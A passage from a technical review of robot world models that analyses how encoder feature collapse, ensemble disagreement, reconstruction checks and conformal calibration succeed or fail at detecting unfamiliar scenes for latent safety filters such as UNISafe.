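Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the table, random and expert recordings gave almost the same reconstruction quality but planning scores of 0.228 and 0.362. Recordings without any actions doubled the reconstruction figure in decibels but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.163. The scores are noisy, with only three test episodes per task. The planner also starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, which may have caused part of the drop if that policy learned from recordings in which the agent does nothing. Still, the model with the badly wrong pictures planned better than two of the models with good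 ones, so its latent states must have kept some useful information that the pictures didn't show.

### Pixel error and the latent round trip

A robot with a decoder can compare each camera image with its reconstruction while it operates. If the encoder has mapped an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state, the decoder reconstructs the familiar scene, and the difference from the camera image shows what the encoding lost. In the maze, whole walls would be out of place.

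Small objects are harder to detect because the error is averaged over all pixels. Suppose the reconstruction leaves out an object whose brightness differs from the background by 0.5, so that each of its pixels has a squared error of 0.25. If the object covers 2 per cent of the image, it adds 0.005 to the average, more than 30 times the normal error of about 0.00015. If it covers 0.02 per cent, about ten pixels in a frame of this size, it adds only 0.00005. The total is then about 0.0002, which an ordinary frame with a little more detail could easily reach.

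Averaging over small patches instead of the whole frame would help, because the same ten pixels raise the average within a single patch of 14 by 14 pixels by about 0.013. But a frame has 256 such patches, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

Hansen and Wang use a different check, the latent round trip. It decodes a latent state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the starting point:

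u = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. No camera image is necessary, so the check also works on imagined states, for which no real image exists.

The two-number encoder from earlier, z = x₁ + w·x₂, shows what each check can detect. Suppose the decoder turns a state z into (z, 0), with the first number limited to the familiar range from 0 to 1. If w is 0, the unfamiliar input (0.4, 3) has the state 0.4, which decodes to (0.4, 0) and encodes to 0.4 again. The round-trip difference is zero, although the reconstruction has lost the warning light. If w is 1, the same input has the state 3.4. The decoder limits this to (1, 0), which encodes to 1, so the round-trip difference is 2.4.

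Decoding a latent state and re-encoding the resulting image gives almost no signal when collapse is complete, because a fully familiar state decodes to a familiar image and comes back nearly unchanged. This test could therefore miss the maze that Hansen and Wang describe if the encoder mapped that maze to exactly the same state as a training maze.

The check still worked in their study. Before any retraining, the average result, divided by the amount of motion in the scene, was 3.860 on the unseen tasks and 1.325 on the seen ones. The latent states of the new scenes therefore can't have been fully familiar, so the collapse must have been partial. They also applied the check to states predicted by the dynamics model, which adds that model's errors to the result. Those errors were probably not the main cause of the higher figure on unseen tasks, since retraining only the dynamics model on random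 actions left it at 4.167, while retraining the tokenizer too lowered it to 1.201.

The evidence that the check predicts hallucination in general is weaker than it looks. On held-out recordings, the check identified the training tasks on which the model predicted worse than the trivial forecast with an AUROC of 0.919, but the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.927. For tasks in which the model ignored the action, the check did better than motion, scoring 0.887 against 0.803. Neither test covered perceptual hallucination or included an unseen task.

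Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, compared a pixel check with a latent check image by image. They trained an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that learn to reproduce their input, on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. A second autoencoder learned to reproduce the first one's latent states, and they used its error as the latent check. They set alarm thresholds so that the two checks together falsely flagged about 5 per cent of familiar digits.

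The pixel check flagged 87.6 per cent of the 8s, and the latent check only 12.4 per cent. The latent state of an 8 resembled that of a 5, which is feature collapse, and the missing strokes appeared only in the pixels. For the 1s, the pixel check flagged 12.3 per cent and the latent check 57.6 per cent, because the autoencoder could reconstruct a 1 fairly well from a latent state unlike those of the training digits. Both checks missed 87 per cent of the 9s, perhaps because a 9 looks so much like a 4 or a 7.

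### When unfamiliar images look ordinary

A low reconstruction error does not show that an image is familiar. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this for linear autoencoders in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose every familiar input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). A linear autoencoder can store each pair as one number, its position along the diagonal, and will then also reproduce (1000, 1000) perfectly. Networks with ReLU activations can do the same, because their units stop switching on or off beyond the edge of the training data, which makes the network linear there.

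Bouman and Heskes also searched the latent space of an autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s for images with a low error. They found a shape that matched none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. Such shapes appeared with only some random starting weights. The shape's latent state, (1000, 1000), lies far outside the familiar range, so this isn't feature collapse, and a check on latent states would catch it.

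Reconstruction error can be lower on unfamiliar blurred images than on sharp images like those a model was trained on. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which pushes its latent states towards a simple random distribution, on sharp photographs. It reconstructed sharp images at 27.59 dB and heavily blurred ones at 37.01 dB, where a higher figure means a smaller error, because coarse shapes are easier to reproduce than fine detail. A robot that relied on such a model might therefore get a lower error if its lens were smeared.

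Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that image probability also fails as a test for unfamiliar images, though it seems more principled and many generative models can calculate it. They trained a model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then calculated how many bits it would need to encode new images. It needed 3.464 bits per pixel value for new photographs of the same kind but only 2.389 for photographs of house numbers, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the unfamiliar photographs were more probable under the model. Two other types of generative model gave similar results.

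Feature collapse can't be the explanation here, because Glow is invertible and maps every image to its own latent state. An encoder can keep all the information in an image and still not give later steps a usable measure of novelty.

A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), suggests that the most probable images are not the typical ones. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all random draws lie about 55 standard deviations from that centre. An input near the centre therefore has a higher density than any familiar example, yet is unlike all of them. For this reason, the paper's test also flags inputs with unusually high density, and it detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases.

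*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traces the problem to models assigning the highest probabilities to simple images, and corrects for each image's complexity. Such corrections partly work, but *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that they still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers.

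A more accurate generative model is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a test with a simple probability model of an image classifier's features. As the researchers deliberately worsened the model's fit to the familiar data, the model became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Scoring whether a latent state looks valid

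Some recent detectors score the latent state rather than the image. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) does this for DINO-WM, a world model that uses a large pretrained vision encoder. It takes real pairs of consecutive latent states, adds random noise to the later state in each pair, and trains a network to output a vector pointing from the noisy state back towards valid ones. When the robot runs, the network receives the current latent state and the predicted next one. For a small noise level σ, the vector's length is about r/σ², where r is the distance from the prediction to the nearest valid state, so a long vector means a suspicious prediction. The vector has a separate part for each patch of the image, which shows where the error lies.

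MEND separated the better half of the model's predictions from the worse half with an AUROC of 0.80 in a task called Wall, where the agent has to get through a door, and 0.69 in a maze. A much simpler detector, a single bell curve fitted to valid states, scored 0.65 and 0.63. Moving each prediction a short way in the direction MEND gave for it reduced the error by 6.4 per cent in Wall and 3.0 per cent in the maze. These were ordinary prediction errors in environments the model had trained on, so the scores do not measure how MEND would respond to an unfamiliar scene.

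The method also cannot detect a wrong prediction that looks like a valid state, as Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show that such errors become common when a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. In the same Wall task, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted outcomes kept improving. The planner had found actions for which the model wrongly predicted success. All but one of the failing plans in this task ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real frame. Across this and a second task, scores calculated from the predictions separated failing plans from working ones with AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.63.

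Tian and colleagues improved the planner by adding a small network that estimates the actions from the predicted states. The planner penalises plans whose proposed actions don't match the estimate, which raised success on Wall to 76 per cent. They call this a round-trip check, although it doesn't decode or re-encode images. Alrasheed and colleagues had tried using a similar comparison to detect ordinary prediction errors on Wall, but it scored 0.49, no better than chance. The comparison may work only when a search has been exploiting the model's mistakes.

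MEND assumes the current latent state is correct. If the encoder has mapped an unfamiliar scene to a familiar state, the dynamics model makes an ordinary prediction from that state, and MEND scores the prediction as valid.

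## Why dynamics models that share an encoder miss the novelty

When an encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state, adding more dynamics models does not reveal the mistake. The proof takes only a few lines. Let x be a familiar image and x′ an unfamiliar one, and suppose the encoder E gives both the same latent state z. An ensemble has M members, and member k predicts fₖ(z, a) after action a. Then, for every member and every action,

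fₖ(E(x′), a) = fₖ(z, a) = fₖ(E(x), a)

The ensemble disagreement U depends only on these M predictions. Since each prediction is the same for both images, U is the same too.

The argument does not depend on the size of M, so a thousand members do no better than five. The members can also have different starting weights, training recordings or architectures, and the result still holds if they all use the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues prove it for any function of the latent state and the action, which includes the failure classifier, the safety value function and any density model fitted to latent states. They also point out that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the observation contained it.

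Training the ensemble members for longer doesn't help, because they learn only from the encoder's output. Seo and colleagues train each member on recorded transitions, and the encoder produces both the starting state and the next state the member must predict. When the members agree, this shows only that the recordings determine what usually follows the latent state z, not that z describes the image well.

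Dreamer's encoder also uses a memory of earlier steps, but this memory doesn't help detect an unfamiliar object that never changes the encoder's output. Suppose two episodes start in the same latent state and contain the same actions, but one has an unfamiliar object in view. If the encoder produces the same 32 numbers for both images at the first step, the memories match at the second step, because each memory depends only on the previous latent state and action. If the numbers keep matching at each later step, the memories match until the end of the episode. (Dreamer samples these numbers at random, so strictly their distributions match.) An object that stays in view for a minute is then no easier to detect than one that appears for a single frame. But if the object changes the 32 numbers even once, the change enters the memory and can affect every later state.

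### When the latent states are close but not equal

Exact equality is rare, so the approximate version of the argument matters more in practice. Suppose that moving the latent state by one unit changes the disagreement by at most L, whatever the action. Then

|U(E(x′), a) − U(E(x), a)| ≤ L · ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

For example, suppose the disagreement on the familiar image is 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.5, and L is 2. If the two latent states are 0.01 apart, the disagreement on the unfamiliar image is at most 0.12. The alarm can't go off unless the encoder puts the unfamiliar image at least 0.2 away from the familiar one. Even a larger distance may not be enough, because the bound is only an upper limit on how much the disagreement changes.

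The familiar image x can show a different scene from x′, because what matters is the distance to the nearest familiar state. That distance can be zero even when the encoder responds to the novelty, as with the lit warning light in the two-number example with w = 0.1.

The bound excludes very little if L is large, because two nearby latent states can then in principle have very different disagreements. Ordinary training does not keep L small, and Seo and colleagues do not report a value for their ensemble. The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect, although it measured a safety classifier rather than an ensemble, and the block it tested had appeared in training. The classifier's score differed by at most 0.00016 between the two scenes of a pair. Dividing that by the median distance within a pair gives a slope of about 13 per typical distance between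 scenes. This figure is rough because it combines a maximum with a median, but it suggests that the classifier is fairly steep. Even so, the distances within pairs were so small that the filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116.

Latent distance has no natural unit. Multiplying every latent state by ten makes the distances ten times larger and L ten times smaller, so only the product of distance and L is meaningful. A small latent distance also doesn't reliably indicate a small physical difference. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) warn in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that a state close to a plausible one can still represent something physically impossible.

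### How UNISafe measures disagreement

To build their filter, UNISafe, Seo and colleagues first train a Dreamer world model and freeze it. Then they encode the training recordings and train an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state, using ten networks for the car and five for each of two robot-arm tasks. They decided against training several complete world models, mainly because it would take more compute and training could be unstable. All the networks in the ensemble therefore depend on the same encoder.

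Each member predicts a bell curve for every number in the next latent state. The variance of the curve represents randomness in the process, and differences between the members' curves represent lack of knowledge. To separate the two, Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

U = H(average of the members' distributions) − average of the members' H

H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how spread out a distribution p is:

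H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz

If all members predict the same wide curve, their average is that same curve, and U is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average is much wider than any single curve, and U is large.

For bell curves, U has an exact formula that needs no random sampling. In one dimension, members i and j with means μᵢ and μⱼ and variances vᵢ and vⱼ have the overlap

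cᵢⱼ = exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / (2(vᵢ + vⱼ))) / √(vᵢ + vⱼ)

and the divergence is

U = −log(average of all M² overlaps) + average of log cᵢᵢ

If two members both predict a variance of 0.5, with means 0 and 2, their variances add up to 1. Each member's overlap with itself is then 1, and the overlap between the two is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The four overlaps average (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.568. The second term is zero because log 1 = 0, so U = −log 0.568, or about 0.57. If both means are equal, all four overlaps are 1 and U is 0. If the means are 0 and 2 but both variances are 8, U is only about 0.06, because a gap of 2 is unremarkable with that much predicted noise.

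The divergence U also cannot exceed log M, however far apart the members' predictions are. This limit is 0.69 for two members, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten.

The two-member example shows how a value of L could be calculated. With both variances fixed at 0.5, the divergence U changes by at most about 0.39 per unit change in the gap between the means. If moving the latent state by one unit moves each member's mean by at most 2, the gap changes by at most 4, so L is about 1.6. When an unfamiliar image's latent state is 0.01 from a familiar image's, the values of U for the two images therefore differ by at most about 0.016.

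UNISafe treats a transition as a failure if its divergence exceeds a threshold τ. In the recursion that defines the safety value function, the failure score l(z) becomes

min{ l(z), κ(τ − U) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The value function then turns negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or a transition the ensemble disagrees about. It learns this from imagined trajectories of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm, all starting from recorded observations. While the robot is running, the filter overrides a proposed action if its divergence exceeds τ or if the predicted next state has too low a safety value. Seo and colleagues also describe a rule that halts the robot if even the backup action's divergence exceeds τ.

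### What the filter caught

One of the car tests contained no recorded failures. The forbidden region was everything more than 0.6 metres from the centre line on either side, and none of the 1,000 training drives entered it, so the filter had to find the region from uncertainty alone. Seo and colleagues compared the divergence with density models, which estimate how common a latent state, or a latent state paired with an action, was in the recordings. They could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. The table lists the share of unsafe states caught as the true negative rate, because a "positive" in this test is a safe state.

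| Measure of uncertainty | Unsafe states caught | Safe states recognised | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state alone | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.640 |
| Density of the latent state and action | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.769 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.967 |
| Ensemble disagreement, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.98 | not reported |
| Ensemble disagreement, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.85 | not reported |

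Disagreement did best, but only with a well-chosen threshold. The maximum disagreement score for an ensemble of ten is 2.30, and raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states.

A second car test used the disc-shaped obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 expert drives that kept well clear of it and 50 random drives, some of which hit it. A filter without the disagreement term wrongly classified 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car was safe but pointed towards the disc, UNISafe kept 82 per cent of drives safe, compared with 63 per cent for the other filter. Over about 10,000 starting positions, the two were almost equal, at 97 and 98 per cent. When the training data covered more situations, with 500 or more random drives, both filters classified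 states equally well.

Driving out of the picture was safe but unfamiliar, so Seo and colleagues switched off the disagreement penalty there using the car's true position, information that a real robot would not have.

In a simulated block-plucking task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, the failure rate was 0.41 with no filter, 0.30 with a filter that ignored disagreement and 0.20 with UNISafe. Including disagreement raised the success rate only from 0.68 to 0.72, while the rate of attempts left incomplete when time ran out rose from 0.01 to 0.08, so more of the avoided failures became timeouts than successes. A variant that did not separate randomness from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often than UNISafe (0.18) but timed out more often (0.28). It was overly cautious,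 as one would expect of a filter that backs away from ordinary noise.

The largest difference was on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues took 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked the tower over and replayed them with a filter in place. The tower fell in 41 replays (82 per cent) with the filter that ignored disagreement and in 4 (8 per cent) with UNISafe. They had given the filter that ignored disagreement a stricter safety threshold to compensate for its tendency to overestimate safety.

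### An unfamiliar transition is not an unfamiliar image

These are good results for detecting unfamiliar transitions, meaning combinations of a latent state and an action that are rare in the recordings. They are much weaker evidence that unfamiliar images can be detected, because the density of the latent state alone scored poorly.

When the world model simulates a drive into an unrecorded region, it often predicts a familiar latent state, as when the car appeared to jump to a safe spot. A density model that receives only the predicted state cannot detect the novelty. Disagreement among the dynamics models detects it better because it depends on the state before the jump and the action that led to it, a combination that is rare in the recordings.

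When the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to a familiar latent state, the ensemble receives only the familiar state. If the action is also ordinary, the combination of state and action is familiar and the ensemble members agree. Seo and colleagues reject the density of latent states as a measure of novelty because unfamiliar situations can end up among familiar latent states. The same objection applies to their own measure when the encoder has collapsed an image.

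Seo and colleagues' main tests barely challenged the encoder in this way. The block-plucking failures came from the robot controller's actions, and the Jenga replays repeated bad action sequences with a tower whose layout varied only slightly. The car tests are a partial exception. To score the filter on states in the forbidden region, they presumably had to encode images of the car in places where no recording showed it. But the car's position varied throughout the training data, so training would have pushed the encoder to represent it. A new kind of obstacle would be a much harder test.

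Disagreement between the dynamics models is a limited signal even for transitions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that this disagreement can shrink during long imagined sequences as the predictions drift back to familiar states.

### The altered scenes that halted the robot

Seo and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They rule out visual distractions and assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state. Yet the strongly altered Jenga scenes still raised the disagreement above the threshold, even for the backup action, so the robot halted.

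The approximate bound implies that the latent states of those scenes were at least (τ − U) / L from any familiar state with disagreement U, so the collapse was not total. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) likewise found that a change of lighting raised disagreement by 13 per cent among predictors that shared a frozen encoder, although a slippery floor lowered it by 23 per cent.

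The divergence formula suggests one reason why drastic changes are easier to detect than small ones. When all the variances are equal, the overlap between two members depends on the squared gaps between them, summed over all the numbers in the latent state. The Jenga model's latent state has 1,536 numbers. If a change to the whole scene makes two members differ by 0.05 on all of them, again with variances of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.56. If a small object makes them differ by the same amount on only 15, the divergence is about 0.01. Real members would not differ so evenly, but many slight differences can add up to a divergence large enough to trigger an alarm, while a few may not.

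The Jenga evidence is also only qualitative. Seo and colleagues show pictures of the scenes that halted the robot and plot the disagreement for some examples, but they don't report how many altered scenes they tried or how many went undetected. A designer would need to know, for instance, how often the robot halts when someone puts a small unfamiliar object beside the tower.

The test with a differently coloured target block is hard to interpret for another reason. Disagreement stayed low, which was right because the colour change was harmless, but it would also have stayed low if the encoder had dropped something that mattered.

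### What calibration on familiar data guarantees

UNISafe chooses its threshold by conformal prediction, which can turn almost any score into an alarm with a limited false-alarm rate. Seo and colleagues set aside 30 recorded trajectories for Jenga and calculated the 90th percentile of disagreement across the transitions in each one. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold τ.

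If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the 30 recorded ones, its level is equally likely to have any of the 31 possible ranks among them. The chance that it does not exceed the 28th smallest recorded level is therefore at least 28/31, or just over 90 per cent. This gives the guarantee that, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, no more than a tenth of the new trajectory's transitions will exceed τ.

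This is an average over all sets of 30 trajectories the engineers might have recorded. For a particular set, the true probability typically differs from the average by about five percentage points. With the 500 calibration trajectories used for the car, the difference is closer to one point.

The argument also holds only if deployment resembles the calibration recordings, and a filter's own interventions can make the two differ. Cao and Bansal mention this problem for their own similar calibration. In their simulated arm task, UNISafe raised the alarm so often that the robot stalled.

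The argument does not involve unfamiliar trajectories, so it cannot limit the number of misses. If each trajectory's disagreement level were replaced with a random number, the argument about ranks would still work, and the alarm would still go off for no more than about 10 per cent of familiar trajectories. But it would also go off for only about 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones and miss the rest. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, derive a limit on the false-positive rate that holds for any outlier detector, which must include useless ones. *Beyond Validity* (2026) likewise describes conformal calibration as giving arbitrary anomaly scores a guarantee that is valid for inliers (familiar data).

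The guarantee does not ensure that unfamiliar trajectories are detected, and feature collapse can cause most of them to be missed. Suppose the encoder gives unfamiliar scenes latent states with the same distribution as those of familiar scenes, and the robot's actions are ordinary. The unfamiliar trajectories then also satisfy the conditions of the guarantee, so at least 90 per cent of them will have disagreement levels no higher than τ. The 10 per cent limit on false alarms therefore also applies to detections.

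Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only familiar data, but argue that a transition above the threshold can be reliably classified as unfamiliar because familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This doesn't follow, because how reliable the classification is also depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. If one transition in a thousand is unfamiliar, and all of those exceed the threshold along with 5 per cent of the familiar ones, only about 2 per cent of the transitions above the threshold are unfamiliar.

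They first set the threshold from the single highest disagreement in each trajectory, which made it so high that many unfamiliar transitions went undetected. Switching to a percentile was sensible and reduced these misses, but the choice came from experience with particular tasks and does not guarantee any limit on misses in a new one.

No general guarantee against misses is possible without some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data reliably, though they also identify practical conditions under which one can. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is one obstacle, but *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is not always learnable even without overlap. An encoder can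 also create overlap by mapping different images, such as one of an empty room and one of a room with a person in it, to the same latent state.

Mootz and colleagues limited misses by calibrating their filter on examples of the hazards they wanted to catch. They took one hazardous action from each of 598 recorded episodes and set the threshold so that the filter would accept a new hazard of the same kind with a probability of at most 2 per cent. With misses limited in this way, a poor latent state leads the filter to refuse more safe actions. The filter that used the world model's latent state refused 30 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16 per cent for a filter with its own safety encoder.

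This method needs recorded hazards, which do not exist for an object nobody has recorded. It also limits only the average share of hazards accepted. The filter on the world model's latent state accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the movable block, which the world model's encoder had left out. With the separate safety encoder, the filter accepted 2.9 per cent of the hazards caused by the block.

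## Telling a collapsed encoder from other causes of low disagreement

When disagreement stays low in an unfamiliar situation, feature collapse is only one possible cause. The camera may not have captured what is new. The dynamics models may receive the evidence but not use it, or a long imagined trajectory may have drifted back to familiar latent states. These causes need different repairs, some of them expensive. For example, a new encoder won't help a robot whose camera can't register the hazard.

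| Where the novelty is lost | Test | Result that points there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Train a classifier to tell changed situations from familiar ones by their raw images | It does no better than chance |
| Encoder | Train a classifier to do the same from latent states | It fails, although the one with raw images succeeds |
| Dynamics model | Alter one part of the model's input and keep the rest | Predictions hardly change, although the latent states contain the evidence |
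| Imagination | Carry out the same actions in the model and in reality | Disagreement falls while the two trajectories move apart |

It makes sense to test the camera first and work inwards, because information missing at one stage cannot reappear at the next. All four tests need examples of the changed situation, so they suit a laboratory better than a deployed robot.

### What the camera cannot capture

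In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot's normal controller left the pan in place, so a latent safety filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An infrared camera could measure the temperature, but an ordinary colour camera showed only whether some of the wax had melted. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

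They call this an estimation gap, because the images do not show whether the robot is currently breaking the safety rule. In a prediction gap, the images show a failure once it happens but give too little warning. Their example is a robot pouring from an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. Across 50 pours from a full bottle, the colour-only world model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the robot's finger made that mistake once.

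To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about a safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Training a linear classifier on the encoder's output gives an estimate of H(Y | X). Apart from sampling error, the classifier's average log loss on new data cannot be lower than H(Y | X), so subtracting that loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information the observation provides about Y. Dividing by H(Y) scales the result to between 0 and 1.

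For the wax, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Accuracy makes the difference look much smaller, at 87 and 97 per cent, because most frames are safe. If one frame in ten is unsafe, a classifier that labels every frame safe is right 90 per cent of the time but never detects an unsafe one.

This score alone cannot distinguish a poor sensor from a poor encoder, because the classifier works on the encoder's output. Another of their experiments suggests that the sensor is the more likely cause. They trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too, so training strongly favoured keeping any visible sign of temperature. The score was 0.15, no better than before. A classifier trained on the raw images would have been a more direct test.

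The extra training made the filter lift the pan in all 20 trials, though it did so earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, even though it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was.

For the rice, they tightened the filter until it should let through only about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, the colour-only filter and the filter with touch both allowed 14 per cent of pours. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent and the colour-only filter 18 per cent. As in the maze, the filter with less information refused more safe actions.

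Temperature and the contents of the bottle both varied in the training recordings, so they were hidden but not unfamiliar. The same test applies to an unfamiliar hazard. A slippery floor may look exactly like a dry one in a single image, and the difference may appear only in how things move across it, so the classifier should receive as many consecutive frames as the world model does.

### What a classifier can find in the latent states

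If the raw images show the change, the next step is to check the latent state. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the fault was clearly in the encoder. The world model's encoder almost erased the difference between the two scenes in each pair. By contrast, with an encoder trained only on safety labels, the typical distance within a pair was 0.88 times the distance between scenes from different pairs. Both encoders received the same images, so the camera had captured the block.

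Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator and hard to make elsewhere, so Mootz and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only labelled recordings. They divide the latent space into 100 regions and the actions into nine groups, and treat each combination as a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe transitions to refuse every unsafe one. The overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for the world model's encoder and 44 to 46 per cent for the safety encoder. With 200 regions, it fell to 84 to 86 per cent and 37 per cent. Because the overlap depends on cell size, it is better for comparing encoders than for judging one alone.

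A classifier trained to separate two groups of latent states can get every case right even when the groups are a tiny but consistent distance apart, because it can learn to magnify the difference. An ensemble trained only on familiar data isn't trained to do this, so its members may still agree on both groups. An engineer should therefore report the distance between the groups as well as the classifier's score. A low score doesn't prove that the groups are indistinguishable, because a simple classifier may miss information that a more flexible one would find.

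The result also depends on which numbers the classifier receives. Dreamer's encoder produces a probability distribution, and the model passes on a random sample from it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tried to read a quantity needed for the task from a Dreamer model at four stages of training. At every stage, a simple readout succeeded with the full distribution but failed with the sample, the most likely value or the model's memory. Even 1,024 samples did not match the full distribution. A test on the distribution would have indicated no collapse, although the components that plan and check for safety normally use the sample and the memory.

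### When the dynamics models ignore the evidence

Khan and Šiljak traced low disagreement to the dynamics models in a simulated task called Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their world model was DINO-WM, whose pre-trained encoder stays frozen while the dynamics model trains. The dynamics model receives the latent states of three consecutive frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions, so all its information about the block has to come from the images.

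The experiment used an ensemble of three trained dynamics models and 200 pairs of simulations. Both runs in a pair had the same start and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. At every step, the ensemble predicted the next latent state from the last three real frames. A small network then estimated the block's position from that prediction, so the error could be measured in physical units. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run.

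| Change | Physical error | Observed prediction error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The figures for the shove were measured at the moment it happened, before any frame in the ensemble's input could show it. Two steps later, when all the relevant frames showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. A change of lighting, which altered no physics, raised disagreement to 1.13, more than any physical change did. Khan and Šiljak also set an alarm threshold that 5 per cent of unchanged runs exceeded. Only 2 per cent of runs with a slippery floor and 3 per cent of runs with a shove exceeded it.

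The position readout was off by about 5 pixels in these tests, not much less than the typical 8-pixel error it was used to measure. But this inaccuracy doesn't explain the increase in error on the slippery floor, because removing the readout's own bias made the increase slightly larger, at 3.04 times.

A classifier given the latent states of the same three frames could tell slippery-floor runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder was not the main cause of the low disagreement there. For lighting changes, the classifier scored 1.00. For changes in friction between the pusher and the block, it scored only 0.60 from latent states but 0.88 from raw pixels, so the encoder had lost much of the evidence. The same world model can therefore fail in different components depending on what changes. Khan and Šiljak caution that the classifier may have detected where the block ended up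 rather than the slipperiness itself, in which case 0.77 would overstate how much the latent states reveal about slipperiness.

To test how the dynamics models used the evidence, they kept the current frame and the actions but replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of motion. On the slippery floor, the block typically travels 46 pixels over those three frames, so this should have made the predictions much worse. But the error of the publicly released DINO-WM model fell by 2.5 per cent, and the errors of the three ensemble members rose by only 2 to 3 per cent. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65 per cent, so the models clearly used the earlier frames, but not to work out how the block was moving.

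Their training explains why. In the recordings, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Friction was also the same in every recording, so learning to use it would not have improved the network's predictions. Recordings with varied friction would probably fix this case, but the next environment may differ in some other property that was constant in the recordings.

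Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because its members would all ignore the same evidence. This is plausible if the members differ only in their starting weights, but less certain if they have different encoders or architectures, since some might learn to use motion. Khan and Šiljak list this as a test still to do. Their ensemble was also small and trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the released model. The finding about motion is more secure than the exact disagreement figures because it also held for the released model.

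Disagreement was still useful under training conditions. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead, falling to 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. Disagreement also rose with the block's motion, so it seems to indicate how difficult a prediction is rather than how unfamiliar the world has become. On the slippery floor, the block moved almost twice as far as usual, which should have raised disagreement, but disagreement fell.

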